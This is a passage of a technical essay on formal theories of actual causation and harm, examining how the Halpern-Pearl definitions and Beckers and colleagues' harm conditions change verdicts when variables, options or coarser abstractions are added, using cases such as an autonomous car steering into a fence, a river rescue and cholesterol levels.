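In his 2014 paper on the stability of causation, Halpern discusses a story that Christopher Hitchcock adapted from Eric Hiddleston. An assassin with a lethal poison changes his mind at the last minute and doesn't put it in the victim's coffee. A bodyguard adds an antidote, which would have neutralised the poison. The victim drinks the coffee and survives. Most people would deny that the antidote caused the survival.

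Let R be 1 if the assassin refrains, G be 1 if the bodyguard adds the antidote, and L be 1 if the victim lives. Then L = R or G, and in the actual case, all three variables are 1.

The 2005 definition has the same AC1 and AC3 as the 2015 one, but its AC2 has two parts. The modeller divides the endogenous variables into a group Z, which includes the suspected cause X, and a group W, whose values she may set by hand.

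- AC2(a): for some alternative value x′ and some values w of the variables in W, setting X to x′ and W to w makes the outcome false. The values w need not be the actual ones.
- AC2(b): when X has its actual value x, the outcome stays true whichever of the variables in W she sets to w, and whichever of the variables in Z she returns to their actual values.

AC2(a) alone would admit far too many causes, because it lets the modeller imagine almost any circumstances, so AC2(b) limits it. The 2001 version of AC2(b) required the outcome to hold only when all of W was set to w. This gave the wrong verdict on the prisoner. A loaded a gun for B, B never fired, and C shot the prisoner. If B fires and C does not, A's loading decides whether the prisoner dies, so the 2001 version counts it as a cause. The 2005 version also requires the outcome to hold when any subset of W is set to its values in w. One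 such subset contains only C. If C is set not to fire and B is left alone, B does not fire, just as in the actual case. The prisoner then lives although A loaded the gun, so AC2(b) fails.

To test the antidote, we put R in W and set it to 0, so that there is poison in the coffee. Without the antidote the victim dies, which satisfies AC2(a). With the antidote he lives whether R is 0 or 1, which satisfies AC2(b). So under the 2005 definition, the antidote is a cause of his survival.

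Now add a variable N, which is 1 if the antidote neutralises some poison:

N = (not R) and G,
L = R or N.

N is 0 in the actual context because there was no poison to neutralise. The relations among R, G and L are unchanged. If we again put poison in the coffee, the antidote saves the victim by way of N. But AC2(b) requires him to survive even when N is reset to its actual value of 0, and then he dies. Moving N into W does not help. If N is held at 0, AC2(b) fails again, and if N is held at 1, the victim lives without the antidote, so AC2(a) fails. The antidote is therefore no longer a cause.

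These are also the equations for the heart attack and the cannonball, with death in place of survival. Beckers and colleagues say that most of their account works unchanged with other definitions of actual causality, so we can use the 2005 definition in H2. The account then implies that the cannonball harms Batman in the three-variable model, but not once the model includes K.

Adding a variable to a model can make an event count as a cause or stop it from counting as one. The new variable supplies more candidates for the one witness that AC2(a) requires, but it also supplies more selections of variables for which AC2(b) must hold, any of which could violate it.

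Halpern shows that adding variables can replace part of the definition. If the gun model has a variable for whether B fires the gun that A loaded, A is not a cause under the 2001 version either. He proves that whenever something is a cause under the 2001 version but not the 2005 version, it is no longer a cause under the 2001 version in some conservative extension of the model. He doubts that the added variables are always natural. In one study of software errors, the program's specification determined the variables, so the analysts had no others to add.

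### A verdict that never settles

Without some restriction, a modeller could get any verdict by adding variables. Halpern gives the example of a new variable that copies Billy's throw and shatters the bottle by itself. This gives Billy a new way to break the bottle, so the larger model describes a different situation. To exclude such additions, Halpern requires the larger model to be a conservative extension of the original. This means that both models have the same background variables, and in every context each old variable takes the same value in both, however the modeller sets the other old variables. Halpern proves that any formula containing only old variables, including formulas about interventions on them, is then true in both models or false in both.

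His Theorem 6.1 shows that verdicts can still alternate forever. Let A be 1 if some event happens, and let B be 1 if a person is injured. The injury has utility 0, being unhurt has utility 1, and the default utility is 1. In the first model, M₀, the context sets both variables to 1, and the injury happens whatever A is, so A does no harm.

M₁ adds a variable X₁, which the context sets to 1. The person now escapes injury only if A and X₁ are both 0. For example, A might be a factory's discharge into a river and X₁ a second factory's discharge, either of which is enough to make a swimmer ill. Since the second factory does discharge, the swimmer falls ill whatever A is, as in M₀, so M₁ is a conservative extension of M₀. With the witness X₁ = 0, the swimmer stays well if A is 0 and falls ill if A is 1. She also falls ill if A is 1 and X₁ returns to 1. The 2005 definition therefore makes A a cause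 of the illness, and A harms her.

M₂ adds Y₁, whose equation is Y₁ = X₁. The person now escapes injury only when A, X₁ and Y₁ are all 0, or when A is 1 but X₁ and Y₁ differ. X₁ and Y₁ never differ as long as Y₁ follows its equation, so M₂ is a conservative extension of M₁. But A is no longer a cause. To satisfy AC2(a), a witness has to make both X₁ and Y₁ equal to 0. If it sets both variables, AC2(b) requires the injury to occur with A at 1 even when we set only Y₁ to 0 and X₁ goes back to 1. If it sets only X₁, the injury must still occur when we return Y₁ to 1. In both cases X₁ and Y₁ differ, so the person escapes injury and AC2(b) fails.

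M₃ adds another variable like X₁, M₄ adds another like Y₁, and so on. The table gives the condition for escaping injury in the actual context.

| Model | Variable added | The person escapes injury if | Does A harm her (2005 definition)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| M₀ | none | never | no |
| M₁ | X₁ = 1 | A = 0 and X₁ = 0 | yes |
| M₂ | Y₁ = X₁ | A = 0 and X₁ = Y₁ = 0, or A = 1 and X₁ ≠ Y₁ | no |
| M₃ | X₂ = 1 | as in M₂, or A = 0 and X₂ = 0 | yes |
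| M₄ | Y₂ = X₂ | for j = 1 or j = 2, A = 0 and Xⱼ = Yⱼ = 0, or A = 1 and Xⱼ ≠ Yⱼ | no |

On the comparative account, there is no harm in any of these models, because its verdict on M₀ carries over to every conservative extension. The alternation comes entirely from the 2005 definition of cause.

Y₁ is an artificial variable, and it is hard to think of a river in which two equal readings make a swimmer ill and two unequal ones keep her well. But the alternation does not depend on such equations. Halpern mentions a version with a series of assassins, and one way to build it is to say that the victim survives if every assassin either refrains or has his poison neutralised. Adding an assassin who refrains makes the antidote a cause of the survival. Adding a variable for whether the antidote neutralised *his* poison removes that verdict, and the next assassin restores it. (These equations and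 the harm verdicts in the table come from no published source.)

The construction also works inside any larger model in which A and B are both 1 and neither affects the other. So under the 2005 definition, one extra variable is enough to make an irrelevant event count as harmful. Halpern calls the theorem disconcerting but does not think it is a real problem. He argues that a child who learns that a rock has to hit the bottle to break it should revise her views about causes, and that in practice few further features matter, since people would probably have noticed the relevant ones already. This reply is reasonable for bottles but weaker for harm, where a claimant and a defendant each have a reason to look for another variable.

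### Ranking worlds by normality

Halpern gets stability by restricting the witnesses. Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, had tried to repair a serious defect in the Halpern-Pearl definition by combining it with a theory of defaults, and the 2014 paper uses a later version that he developed with Hitchcock. A *world* is a complete assignment of values to the endogenous variables. The modeller ranks worlds by normality, writing s ⪰ s′ when s is at least as normal as s′. The ranking is reflexive and transitive, but some pairs of worlds may not be comparable.

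The *witness world* is the world that results from setting X to x′ and W to w in the actual context. A strengthened condition, AC2(a⁺), requires the witness world to be at least as normal as the actual one. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Dale Miller observed that people imagining how things might have gone tend to replace unusual features with typical ones. The witness world for the antidote has poison in the coffee, which is less normal than coffee without poison, so the antidote is not a cause even in the model without N. Halpern also describes a milder option, in which every witness counts but a cause ranks higher the more normal its best witness is.

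Theorem 6.3 limits how such verdicts can change when variables are added to the model. The larger model must be a conservative extension, and it must leave unchanged which settings of the old variables lead to worlds at least as normal as the actual one. It must also *respect the equations* of the new variables, meaning that no world in which a new variable departs from its equation is at least as normal as the actual world. Under these conditions, if X = x was not a cause in the smaller model, then either it is still not a cause in the larger one, or some smaller part of X was already a cause in the smaller model.

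The proof has two cases, depending on the values of the new variables in a supposed new witness. If each has the value its equation would give it, then setting it by hand changes nothing, and the old variables would have been a witness in the smaller model. If any has a different value, the witness world is not normal enough, and AC2(a⁺) excludes it.

Because a single event has no smaller part, it can never become a cause if it is not one already (Corollary 6.4). In M₁, the witness requires X₁ = 0, but the equation for X₁ gives 1, so the factory's discharge never becomes harmful and the sequence never starts. Corollary 6.5 also covers joint causes and rules out any series of three models in which the answer goes from yes to no and back to yes. Under the 2005 definition with normality, harm can therefore disappear as variables are added, as the cannonball's does when the model includes K,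 but no later variable can restore it.

Halpern admits that the assumption about equations is strong. A world lists only the endogenous variables, so the normality ranking ignores the context, and most ordinary witnesses violate the equations of the actual context. For example, the witness for Suzy's throw is a world in which neither she nor Billy throws. Both did throw, but it is normal for two people not to throw rocks. Assuming that a new variable respects its equation therefore means treating whatever it did on this occasion as normal.

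The assumption is easy to accept if the second factory discharges every day. If it discharged only once, because a valve broke, then X₁ = 0 is the normal state. The witness is then acceptable, so adding the second factory to the model makes the first factory's discharge harmful. Whether the first factory harmed the swimmer therefore depends on how unusual the second factory's discharge was.

Halpern argues in defence that the variables people leave out usually have their expected values, which is why they go unnoticed. For the assassins, he suggests adding a third value, "not present", and treating it as the normal one. Taking normality into account then clears the bodyguard, however many assassins are added to the model. This defence suits everyday descriptions better than accident inquiries, which look for unexpected failures such as a broken valve.

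### Two scanners and one vote

Joint causes are less stable, even when the assumption holds. Halpern imagines a vote V that two optical scanners record, with readings S₁ = V and S₂ = V. A collector T is 1 if both scanners read 1. The candidate wins if V, S₁ or T is 1. In the actual case, all of them are 1. Suppose a rival loses her job if the candidate wins.

In this first model, the reading S₁ is a cause of the win by itself, because when the vote is set to 0, the candidate wins or loses according to S₁. The pair of readings is not a cause, since AC3 excludes a pair when one member is a cause by itself.

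The second model adds P₁ = S₁ and (not V), which is 1 if the first scanner records a vote that nobody cast. The candidate now wins if V, P₁ or T is 1. Suppose the vote is again set to 0, S₁ is kept at 1, and P₁ is returned to its actual value of 0. The second scanner reads 0 because the vote is 0, so T is 0 and the candidate loses. S₁ therefore fails AC2(b), and S₂ fails in the same way. But if both readings are kept at 1, T is 1 and the candidate wins even with P₁ at 0. The pair is now a cause, and so it harms the rival.

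A third model adds P₂ = T and (not V), and the candidate wins if V, P₁ or P₂ is 1. Returning P₁ and P₂ to 0 now rules out the pair as well, so the verdict on the pair has gone from no harm to harm and back to no harm. All worlds in the first model are equally normal, and only worlds that violate a new equation rank lower, so the example meets every condition of Theorem 6.3. It is a variant of a 2008 example that Halpern used to refute an earlier claim that the revised definition always yields single events as causes.

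Under the 2015 definition, the vote is a but-for cause of the win in all three models. The readings are not part of a cause, because the vote was actually 1 and the candidate wins whatever the readings are.

### Harm that more detail cannot remove

The 2015 definition has no AC2(b). Halpern explains that it does not need one because its witnesses use only actual values, so when X also has its actual value, no variable changes and the outcome still holds. The definition therefore has no test that a cause could fail because a variable was added.

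If a single event is a cause in a model M, it is still a cause in any conservative extension M′ of M. Suppose that in M, X = x rather than x′ causes φ rather than φ′, with the variables W held at their actual values w. By Halpern's result about formulas, every variable of M has the same actual value in M′. So X = x and φ still hold, which gives AC1, and w still lists the actual values of W. The formula [X ← x′, W ← w] φ′ mentions only variables of M, so it is also true in M′, which gives AC2. AC3 holds because X is a single variable, so nothing smaller could replace it.

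The outcome variable, its utilities and the default are the same in both models, so H1 and H3 carry over too. A single event that harmed a person in the smaller model therefore also harms her in the larger one, and strict harm stays strict. The alternation in Theorem 6.1 cannot happen. A is harmless in every one of those models, because X₁, X₂ and the rest are actually 1 and no witness may set them to 0. The heart attack, however, harms Batman once the model includes K, and adding more variables cannot change that.

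(These lines are a derivation from the definitions and not a quotation of a published theorem. Halpern, in *Actual Causality*, his book of 2016, has a section called "The Stability of (Non-)Causality", where a reader can compare his own treatment.)

A joint cause can stop being one when variables are added, but the harm remains. If a pair harms someone in the smaller model, the same argument shows that the pair satisfies AC1 and AC2 in the larger one. Only AC3 can fail, and only because one member has become a cause by itself. In the coffee story without N, the 2015 definition makes the assassin's restraint and the antidote together a cause of the survival, though neither is a cause alone. Adding N and holding it at 0 shows that the restraint is a cause by itself, so the antidote is no longer part of a cause. The restraint remains a cause in every further extension, so the pair can never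 be one again. A pair's verdict can therefore change at most twice, from no to yes and then back to no, and this requires no assumption about normality.

In any one model, the 2015 definition is the strictest of the three. Halpern proves that anything that is part of a cause under the 2015 definition is a cause under the 2001 and 2005 definitions. The 2015 definition therefore usually gives a shorter list of harmful events at first. Adding variables can only lengthen that list, except that a pair of events on it may be reduced to one of its members.

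And it is easy to lengthen. Take any injury B = 1 and any event A = 1 that was not an effect of the injury. Add a variable Q with the equation Q = A, and change the equation for B in one respect: the injury does not happen if A is 0 while Q is 1. Since Q copies A, that combination never arises unless somebody sets Q by hand, so the extension is conservative. But Q is actually 1, so a witness may hold it there, and setting A to 0 then prevents the injury. Any such event can therefore become harmful through the addition of one variable. (This construction comes from no published source either.)

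The standby pipe has this form, with Q equal to 1 while the standby is closed. Whether there was a standby is a fact about the stream, so writing down an equation can't make pipe A harmful. But a model that leaves out Q is consistent with either possibility, so a finding of no harm in that model is provisional, even if the model is accurate about the variables it includes.

Someone who disputes a finding of harm has the opposite difficulty. Richens and colleagues reject H2's verdict that the officer harmed the drowning soldier, but no conservative extension of the model can reverse that verdict, whatever it adds about the sharpshooters, the river or the officer's orders. To reverse it, they would have to change the default, the alternatives or the definition.

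A normality requirement would stop the list from growing. If we add AC2(a⁺) to the 2015 definition and assume that the larger model respects the equations of its new variables, the proof of Theorem 6.3 still works, and it excludes the witness that uses Q. The old witnesses also survive, because the extension does not change how normal their worlds are relative to the actual one. The verdict on a single event then cannot change in either direction. But this means the smallest model fixes the verdict, and in the model with only H, C and D the heart attack did not harm Batman. The witness that makes the heart attack count as harmful sets K to 0 against its equation, so the assumption excludes it too.

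## The car and the river rescue: adding alternatives that were left out

A conservative extension adds variables to a model but doesn't change the possible values of the old ones. Many disputes about harm concern those values. A claimant says the defendant could have done something else, and the defendant replies that he couldn't have, or that it wouldn't have helped. Adding the missing option gives an existing variable a new value, so the results about conservative extensions don't apply.

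### Two options for the car

Beckers and colleagues begin their paper with an autonomous car that detects an unexpected stationary car ahead on a highway. It will crash in 8 seconds. It could alert its driver, Bob, but the design standard gives a driver 10 seconds to take over, so the algorithm steers into the safety fence and injures Bob. If the car had done nothing, the collision would have injured both drivers much more severely. Bob says that the car harmed him, and that with an alert he would have swerved into the oncoming lane and back without a scratch.

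Suppose that the manufacturer programmed only two responses. Let C be 1 if the stationary car is there, and let F be 1 if the autonomous car steers into the fence and 0 if it does nothing. FH is 1 if it hits the fence, and CH is 1 if it hits the stationary car. The equations are

F = C,
FH = F,
CH = C and (not FH).

Bob's outcome O is 0.5 if the car hits the fence, 0 if it hits the stationary car, and 1 if it hits neither. His utility equals O, and the default utility is 1, which means no injury.

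The stationary car is there, so O = 0.5. On the comparative account, Bob's car did not harm him, because the only alternative, F = 0, leads to a worse outcome, O = 0. H1 holds, since 0.5 is below the default. For H2, we hold CH at its actual value of 0 and set F to 0. Bob's car then hits nothing and he is unhurt, so steering into the fence harmed him. But if nothing is held fixed, F = 0 leaves him worse off, so H3 fails and the harm is not strict. CH has the same role here as K had for Batman. In a model with only C, F and O, there is no useful witness, so H2 fails too.

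Like the operator of pipe A with the stronger standby, the manufacturer can admit the harm and argue that the alternative would have been worse. Beckers and colleagues point out that whenever an event harms someone but not strictly, the alternative would have harmed that person strictly. So in the two-option model, the car harms Bob whatever it does. The philosophers Erik Carlson, Jens Johansson and Olle Risberg think that a case with essentially the same structure contains no harm, and they use it to argue against causal definitions of harm. Someone who shares their intuition can still accept that there was no *strict* harm.

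### The option Bob wanted

Now let F have a third value, 2, which represents alerting Bob. The car hits the fence only if F = 1, and it hits the stationary car only if C = 1 and F = 0. If Bob is right about his driving, F = 2 leads to O = 1.

The comparative account now implies that steering into the fence harmed Bob, because an alert would have raised his utility from 0.5 to 1. H1 and H2 still hold, and H3 also holds, so the harm is strict. This verdict no longer depends on CH, because the comparison with an alert needs no witness.

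The amount of harm to Bob is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 in both models. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, define this amount as the largest loss, measured from the default utility or the utility of the contrasting outcome, whichever is lower. They also mention a strict version, which is 0 whenever H3 fails. This version rises from 0 to 0.5 when the alert is added to the list.

Bob and the manufacturer may disagree about whether an alert belongs among the car's options, and about what would have happened if the car had given one. The manufacturer can accept the alert as a third option and still cite the 10 seconds. If Bob would have reacted too late, F = 2 leads to O = 0, and every verdict is the same as in the two-option model. Testing Bob's reactions in a simulator would provide evidence about the second disagreement but not the first.

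### Betty's broken arm

Betty is drowning in a fast river. Veronica grabs her arm and pulls her out, accidentally breaking the arm. The philosopher Seana Shiffrin, who devised the case, holds that Veronica harmed Betty, because she could have pulled her out without breaking the arm.

Let P be 1 if Veronica pulls Betty out of the river as she did, and 0 if she leaves her there. If P is 1, Betty survives, with utility 1. If P is 0, she drowns, with utility 0. The only alternative to the rescue is worse for Betty, so the rescue did not harm her on the comparative account or under H2, whatever the default.

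Let P = 2 stand for a rescue that leaves the arm intact. The outcome now has three values: drowning, surviving with a broken arm, and surviving unhurt. Suppose their utilities are 0, 0.8 and 1. These utilities and the calculations that use them are not from a published source. On the comparative account, Veronica harmed Betty because Betty would have had a utility of 1 instead of 0.8. Under H1 and H2, the answer depends on the default utility d. If d = 1, Veronica strictly harmed her, by 0.2. If d is 0.8 or less, H1 fails and Veronica did not harm her.

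Beckers and colleagues consider two defaults, surviving unhurt and drowning. They call the second "quite defensible", since Betty presumably cares only about getting out alive, in whatever condition. But a default of 0 has the unwelcome consequence that nothing could harm Betty, not even a bystander who pushed her back under, because no outcome is worse than drowning. With a default of 0.8, Veronica does not harm Betty but the bystander still does.

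The verdict changes to harm only if the model includes both the careful rescue and the broken arm. If the modeller adds the careful rescue but records only whether Betty survives, both rescues have the same result and there is no harm. If the modeller records the broken arm but omits the careful rescue, H1 can hold, but H2 fails because the only alternative is drowning.

Two people who agreed about the coarse model may now disagree about the fine one. Suppose both took Betty's default to be "being saved", with utility 1. In the fine model this description covers two outcomes, one worth 0.8 and the other worth 1. Someone who keeps the default at 1 concludes that Veronica did harm, while someone who meant the rescue that actually happened, broken arm included, sets it at 0.8 and concludes that she did not. Averaging the two outcomes also favours one side. If a saved person escapes unhurt with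 probability q, the average utility of being saved is 0.8 + 0.2q, and Veronica's harm is 0.2q. She therefore did no harm only if q is 0 or if the modeller uses the worst way of being saved as the default.

Bob's default does not have this problem. The two-option car model already included an outcome in which Bob is unhurt, although neither option led to it, so "no injury" has utility 1 in both models.

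### Why a longer list can create harm but not remove it

Suppose we add new values to X, the variable for the event, and leave the equations unchanged wherever X has an old value. We also keep the old utilities and the default. Both the comparative account and H2 with H3 require only *some* alternative that meets their conditions. Whether a given alternative meets them depends on the actual case and on what happens under that alternative, and neither has changed. An event that harmed someone, or strictly harmed her, therefore still does so when the list is longer. A new alternative can also meet the conditions when none of the old ones did. And because the amount of harm is a maximum over the list, it can rise but never fall. (This argument comes from no published source.)

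When two events harm someone only as a pair, adding an alternative can make one of them the sole harm. In the version of the stream where one unit is enough to make the neighbour ill and both pipes discharge independently, the pair of discharges harms her, but neither discharge does so alone. We can add a third setting for pipe A, in which it removes as much pollutant from the stream as pipe B adds. She would have stayed well with pipe A at that setting, so pipe A's discharge is now a cause by itself. AC3 therefore excludes the pair, and only pipe A's discharge harms her.

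It is easy to think of an alternative that would have prevented an injury. If a model lets every passer-by throw Betty a rope, each of them has a better alternative, and only H1 can prevent a verdict of harm, which it sometimes fails to do. Richens and colleagues imagine that Alice could give Bob one of her golf clubs but has no obligation to. She does not know that Eve plans to rob Bob and would not dare to if he were holding a club. Alice keeps her clubs, and Eve robs him. Eve clearly harmed Bob, so the default utility must be higher than his utility after the robbery. H1 then holds for Alice too, and so does H2, because giving him a club would have prevented the robbery. Any default that clears Alice also clears Eve. Beckers and colleagues allow the default to vary with the context, but this does not help, because both women act in the same context.

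A modeller could clear Alice of harming Bob by leaving "give Bob a club" off her list of options. The modeller would then be presenting a judgment about what Alice owed Bob as a description of what she could have done.

### The closest alternative and the fixed default

In another case from Carlson, Johansson and Risberg, the Joker sprays tear gas in one of Batman's eyes. Otherwise he would have sprayed both, though he could also have left Batman alone. Let the utilities be 1 for no gas, 0.5 for one eye and 0 for both, with a default of 1. If the model includes only the options of spraying one eye or both, spraying one eye does no harm under any of the definitions. If it also includes leaving Batman alone, the Joker harms him by 0.5, both on the comparative account and strictly under H1 to H3.

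The three philosophers compare the actual event only with its closest alternative, which they take here to be spraying both eyes. This implies that the Joker did no harm, even though leaving Batman alone is also on the list. Beckers and colleagues object that nobody has specified what makes an alternative close. The closest-alternative comparison also lacks the one-way pattern. If the list contains only spraying one eye and using no gas, then using no gas is the closest alternative and the Joker did harm. Adding the option of spraying both eyes removes the verdict of harm, so a villain could avoid that verdict by being ready to do something worse.

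The choice of comparison matters in a different way for Barney, who has a painful disease. He takes Pill A on Monday, skips Pill B on Tuesday, and is partially cured. Taking both pills would have cured him completely, and without Pill A he would not have been cured at all. Carlson and his co-authors deny that taking Pill A harmed him, but they think contrastive accounts imply that it did, because they take the closest situation to be the one in which he took both pills. Beckers and colleagues find no harm, because they compare taking Pill A with not taking it, which would have led to no cure. Their definition does imply that skipping Pill B harmed him, if the default is a full cure. If a modeller replaces the two choices with one choice among four plans (neither pill, A only, B only, or both), then the plan "A only" harmed him, because the alternatives now include taking both, even though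 taking Pill A as a separate event did not harm him.

The formula of Richens and colleagues depends only on the action taken and the default action, so adding other alternatives does not change its result. The table uses a default utility of 1. The default action is doing nothing in the car case, leaving Betty in the river in Veronica's case, and leaving Batman alone in the Joker's case.

| Model | Comparative account | H1 and H2 | H3 as well | Harm against the default action |
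|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, two options | no harm | harm | not strict | 0 |
| Car, three options | harm | harm | strict harm | 0 |
| Rescue, two options | no harm | no harm | no harm | 0 |
| Rescue, three options | harm | harm | strict harm | 0 |
| Tear gas, two options | no harm | no harm | no harm | undefined |
| Tear gas, three options | harm | harm | strict harm | 0.5 |

The formula has no value in the fifth row because the default action is missing from the model. In the other rows, its value depends on the choice of default. The harm would be 0.5 in the second row if alerting Bob were the default, and 0.2 in the fourth row if the careful rescue were the default.

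Richens and colleagues give no general method for choosing the default action, but say that questions about harm usually imply one. If a patient dies because a doctor neglected to give the standard treatment, the comparison is with giving it, whereas if a passer-by with no duty of care does the same, the comparison is with doing nothing, so he did no harm. They also answer the complaint that their formula can never blame a doctor who follows the guidelines. They say the default is only a baseline, not a moral standard, so someone asking whether the standard drug harmed a patient can compare it with no drug. This is a fair reply, but it means the questioner has to know which comparison is relevant before the formula can help.

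The two sides apply these views to medicine, where the judgment of harm again depends more on the list of options than on any of the equations. Beckers and colleagues compare all the available treatments at once. A drug that never leaves anyone worse off than no treatment can then harm patients who die but would have survived on a second drug. In their example, 16% of patients are harmed in this way. Richens and colleagues answer that doctors would call the first drug less effective for those patients, not harmful. Beckers and colleagues reply that if no treatment is the default, a doctor who treats nobody harms nobody.

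### A shorter list is not a summary

The two-option car model is less detailed than the three-option one, but it is not an abstraction of it. Every fine state needs a coarse counterpart, so the states in which the car alerts Bob must be mapped to either F = 0 or F = 1. If they are mapped to F = 0, that value means "did not steer into the fence". But with the stationary car ahead, doing nothing leads to O = 0 and alerting Bob leads to O = 1, so the coarse intervention would have to produce both outcomes in the same context. Mapping the alert states to F = 1 fails in the same way, with outcomes of 0.5 and 1. A modeller could also merge the conflicting outcomes, but in the first case a single outcome would then cover both a severe injury and no injury.

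The two-option model is a *restriction* of the larger one. It keeps only some of the options and gives correct results for those. It meets the commuting condition only if the modeller disallows setting F to 2, the intervention Bob's complaint relies on.

For Betty, a two-option model can be a constructive abstraction of the three-option model if its action is "rescues her, by whatever means" and its outcome is "survives, in whatever condition". Setting P to 1 or 2 and then coarsening gives the same result as the coarse intervention, a rescue that Betty survives, and the two models agree on every other intervention too. Yet the two-option model implies no harm, while the three-option model implies strict harm if the default is 1. They can differ because the commuting condition concerns only what happens, not how good it is, so an abstraction can merge two outcomes with different utilities.

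In the 2024 version of their paper, Beckers and colleagues suggest that a policymaker facing many variables may want to abstract the model and evaluate harm at the higher level. Following this advice would change the verdict on Betty's rescue, unless the modeller also requires merged outcomes to have the same utility.

### Which options count

The facts of a case sometimes settle which options exist. Beckers and colleagues describe a restaurant bill of $100, with a customary tip of $20. Alice has only $5 with her, the restaurant takes tips in cash, and there is no cash machine nearby. If each dollar of the tip is worth 0.01 to the waiter, the default utility is 0.2. A $5 tip is below the default but does him no harm, because Alice cannot give more. A $1 tip harms him by 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.04. If she had $30 with her, a $5 tip would harm him by 0.2 − 0.05 = 0.15.

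But the cash in Alice's wallet determines her options only from the moment the bill arrives. She could have gone to a cash machine on the way to dinner, and the car could have been driving more slowly before its sensors detected anything. The earlier a modeller starts, the more options there are, and by the argument above, adding options can only make a finding of harm more likely.

For Veronica, it is less clear what would make an option available. Klocksiem, who defends the comparative account, writes that it "seems possible" to rescue someone without breaking her arm. That may be true of rescues in general but not of this one, given the current and Veronica's grip. And since the fracture was an accident, avoiding it may have been a matter of luck, not choice. This would be a good reason not to blame her, but a weaker reason to deny that she harmed Betty, because an event can be harmful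 without anyone having chosen it, as Batman's heart attack was. Beckers and colleagues keep blame separate from harm for this reason. So blame is better judged against what the agent could have chosen, and harm against everything that could have happened. But that longer list of alternatives again includes rescues by all the passers-by with ropes.

Beckers and colleagues leave open which list of options is right. They say that reasonable people can disagree about whether a careful rescue was possible, and that they would not generally expect a unique correct model. They want guidelines for choosing variables, values and defaults, and they know of no earlier discussion of how to choose defaults. Their analysis of the car case is meant only to state precisely what Bob and the manufacturer disagree about, not to resolve the conflict. This is useful to the two parties, but a court would still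 have to choose a list. Because adding options to the model can create a finding of harm but never remove one, it would be reasonable for a court to ask the person alleging harm to show that the missing option existed and would have worked. The defendant gains nothing by adding options of his own, so he has to challenge the claimant's option, its predicted result, or the default.

A defendant may instead argue that his own rules determined which alternatives were available. Beckers and colleagues describe a hospital whose software reads brain scans more accurately overall than humans do, but sometimes misses an operable tumour. A patient dies after such a miss. The hospital argues that using the software is the best policy, so the death should be compared only with outcomes that were possible under that policy. Beckers and colleagues treat this as a disagreement about the default, but it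 can just as well be about the alternatives. The car manufacturer is in a similar position, since it decided that the car would have only two responses.

A modeller can answer both defendants by also treating the decision about the rules as an event. Let E be 0 if the manufacturer programs two responses and 1 if it also programs the alert. Suppose that with three responses the car would have alerted Bob. This variable is not in any published model. Setting E to 1 gives O = 1, so the manufacturer's decision strictly harmed Bob, even if the car could do nothing better with the two responses it had. The law may assign responsibility in a similar way. The Law Commissions of England and Wales and of Scotland have recommended that manufacturers, not drivers, should answer for the crashes of self-driving cars.

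## Cholesterol and aspirin: one coarse cause made up of unlike fine ones

The two-option model of Betty's rescue merged a careful rescue with a careless one, but it still gave a definite verdict because she would survive either one. If the merged states lead to different outcomes, however, there are several answers to what would have happened instead, and a claim of harm may be neither true nor false.

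The standard example is total cholesterol, the sum of the two main forms in the blood, low-density lipoprotein (LDL) and high-density lipoprotein (HDL). Spirtes and Scheines, in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, imagine researchers who conclude that high total cholesterol causes heart disease and therefore recommend low-cholesterol diets. Unknown to them, LDL causes the disease and HDL prevents it. Low-cholesterol diets change the two in different proportions, so experiments with these diets give conflicting results. The example is hypothetical, and the argument doesn't depend on whether HDL really protects the heart.

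Spirtes and Scheines call an intervention on a variable ambiguous when setting its value leaves open the values of the underlying variables that cause the effect. In their example, LDL and HDL can each be low or high. The chance of heart disease is 0.4 if both are low, 0.1 if only HDL is high, 0.8 if only LDL is high, and 0.3 if both are high. Total cholesterol is "medium" when exactly one of them is high, so setting it to medium gives a risk of either 0.1 or 0.8. The overall rate of disease in their population works out to about 0.48, so the intervention could cut a person's risk to about a fifth of that rate or raise it to about two thirds above it.

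They consider four ways to answer someone who asks how a medium level of total cholesterol affects the heart: report the whole range of effects, put probabilities on the underlying variables, reply "can't tell", or give one of the possible figures as if it were the only one. They call the last answer misleading, and point out that a randomised trial would produce it. The trial would measure the effect of whatever mixture of LDL and HDL its treatment brought about, and the results would not show that another mixture could have had the opposite effect.

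### A rise of twenty points

Harm happens to a particular patient, so we need a model of one. Let L and H be a patient's LDL and HDL in milligrams per decilitre, and let D be 1 if she develops heart disease. The equation is

D = 1 if L − H > 100, and D = 0 otherwise.

Being well has utility 1, being ill has utility 0, and the default utility is 1. A drug moves the patient from an LDL of 140 and an HDL of 60 to an LDL of 165 and an HDL of 55. The difference rises from 80 to 110, and she falls ill. (This model, its figures and the verdicts on it come from no published source.)

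If the default action is not to give the drug, the drug harmed her under all the definitions. The fine model also shows which part of the change was responsible. If LDL were back at 140 and HDL still at 55, the difference would be 85 and she would be well. If HDL were back at 60 and LDL still at 165, the difference would be 105 and she would be ill. So the rise in LDL harmed her, and the five-point fall in HDL did not.

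Her doctor, who knows only her total cholesterol, sees it rise from 200 to 220 and says that the rise harmed her. Whether this is true depends on what would have happened with a total of 200. With an LDL of 140 and an HDL of 60, she would have been well. With an LDL of 155 and an HDL of 45, the difference would have been 110 and she would have been ill anyway. In general, a total of 200 makes her ill only if her LDL is above 150. The doctor's claim is therefore true for some splits and false for others, and nothing in the coarse model determines which split she would have had.

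A total of 200 need not mean an LDL of 140 and an HDL of 60. Those were her readings before the drug, so they show what would have happened without it. Her total could also have stayed at 200 while her LDL rose by 15 and her HDL fell by 15, and then she would have fallen ill with no rise in the total.

Beckers and colleagues require only *some* alternative that would have left the person better off. Some splits of 200 keep her well, but this doesn't settle the matter, because we can't treat the splits of a total as alternatives to it. If we could, a total of 220 could harm her compared with a total of 220, since an LDL of 160 and an HDL of 60 also add up to 220, and their difference of exactly 100 would have kept her well. But an event can't harm someone by comparison with itself.

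Some claims about the total are definite. If the total is 100 or less, the difference cannot exceed 100, so she is well on every split. A total of 220 rather than 100 therefore harmed her. For any total above 100, she is ill if it is all LDL and well if it is half LDL and half HDL. On the comparative account, a claim of harm is definite when, in her own context, the patient would have been better off under every realiser of the contrast or under none. The realisers of the actual total can differ in their effects, because we know which one she had.

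### The condition that fails

Xia and Bareinboim (2025), in *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations*, discuss the general requirement under the name *abstract invariance condition*. It says that a coarse model may merge two fine values only if they have the same effects at the coarse level. As before, τ maps fine states to coarse ones. Let f(v, u) be the values that the fine equations give, in context u, to the variables behind one coarse variable when their causes have the values in v. The condition is

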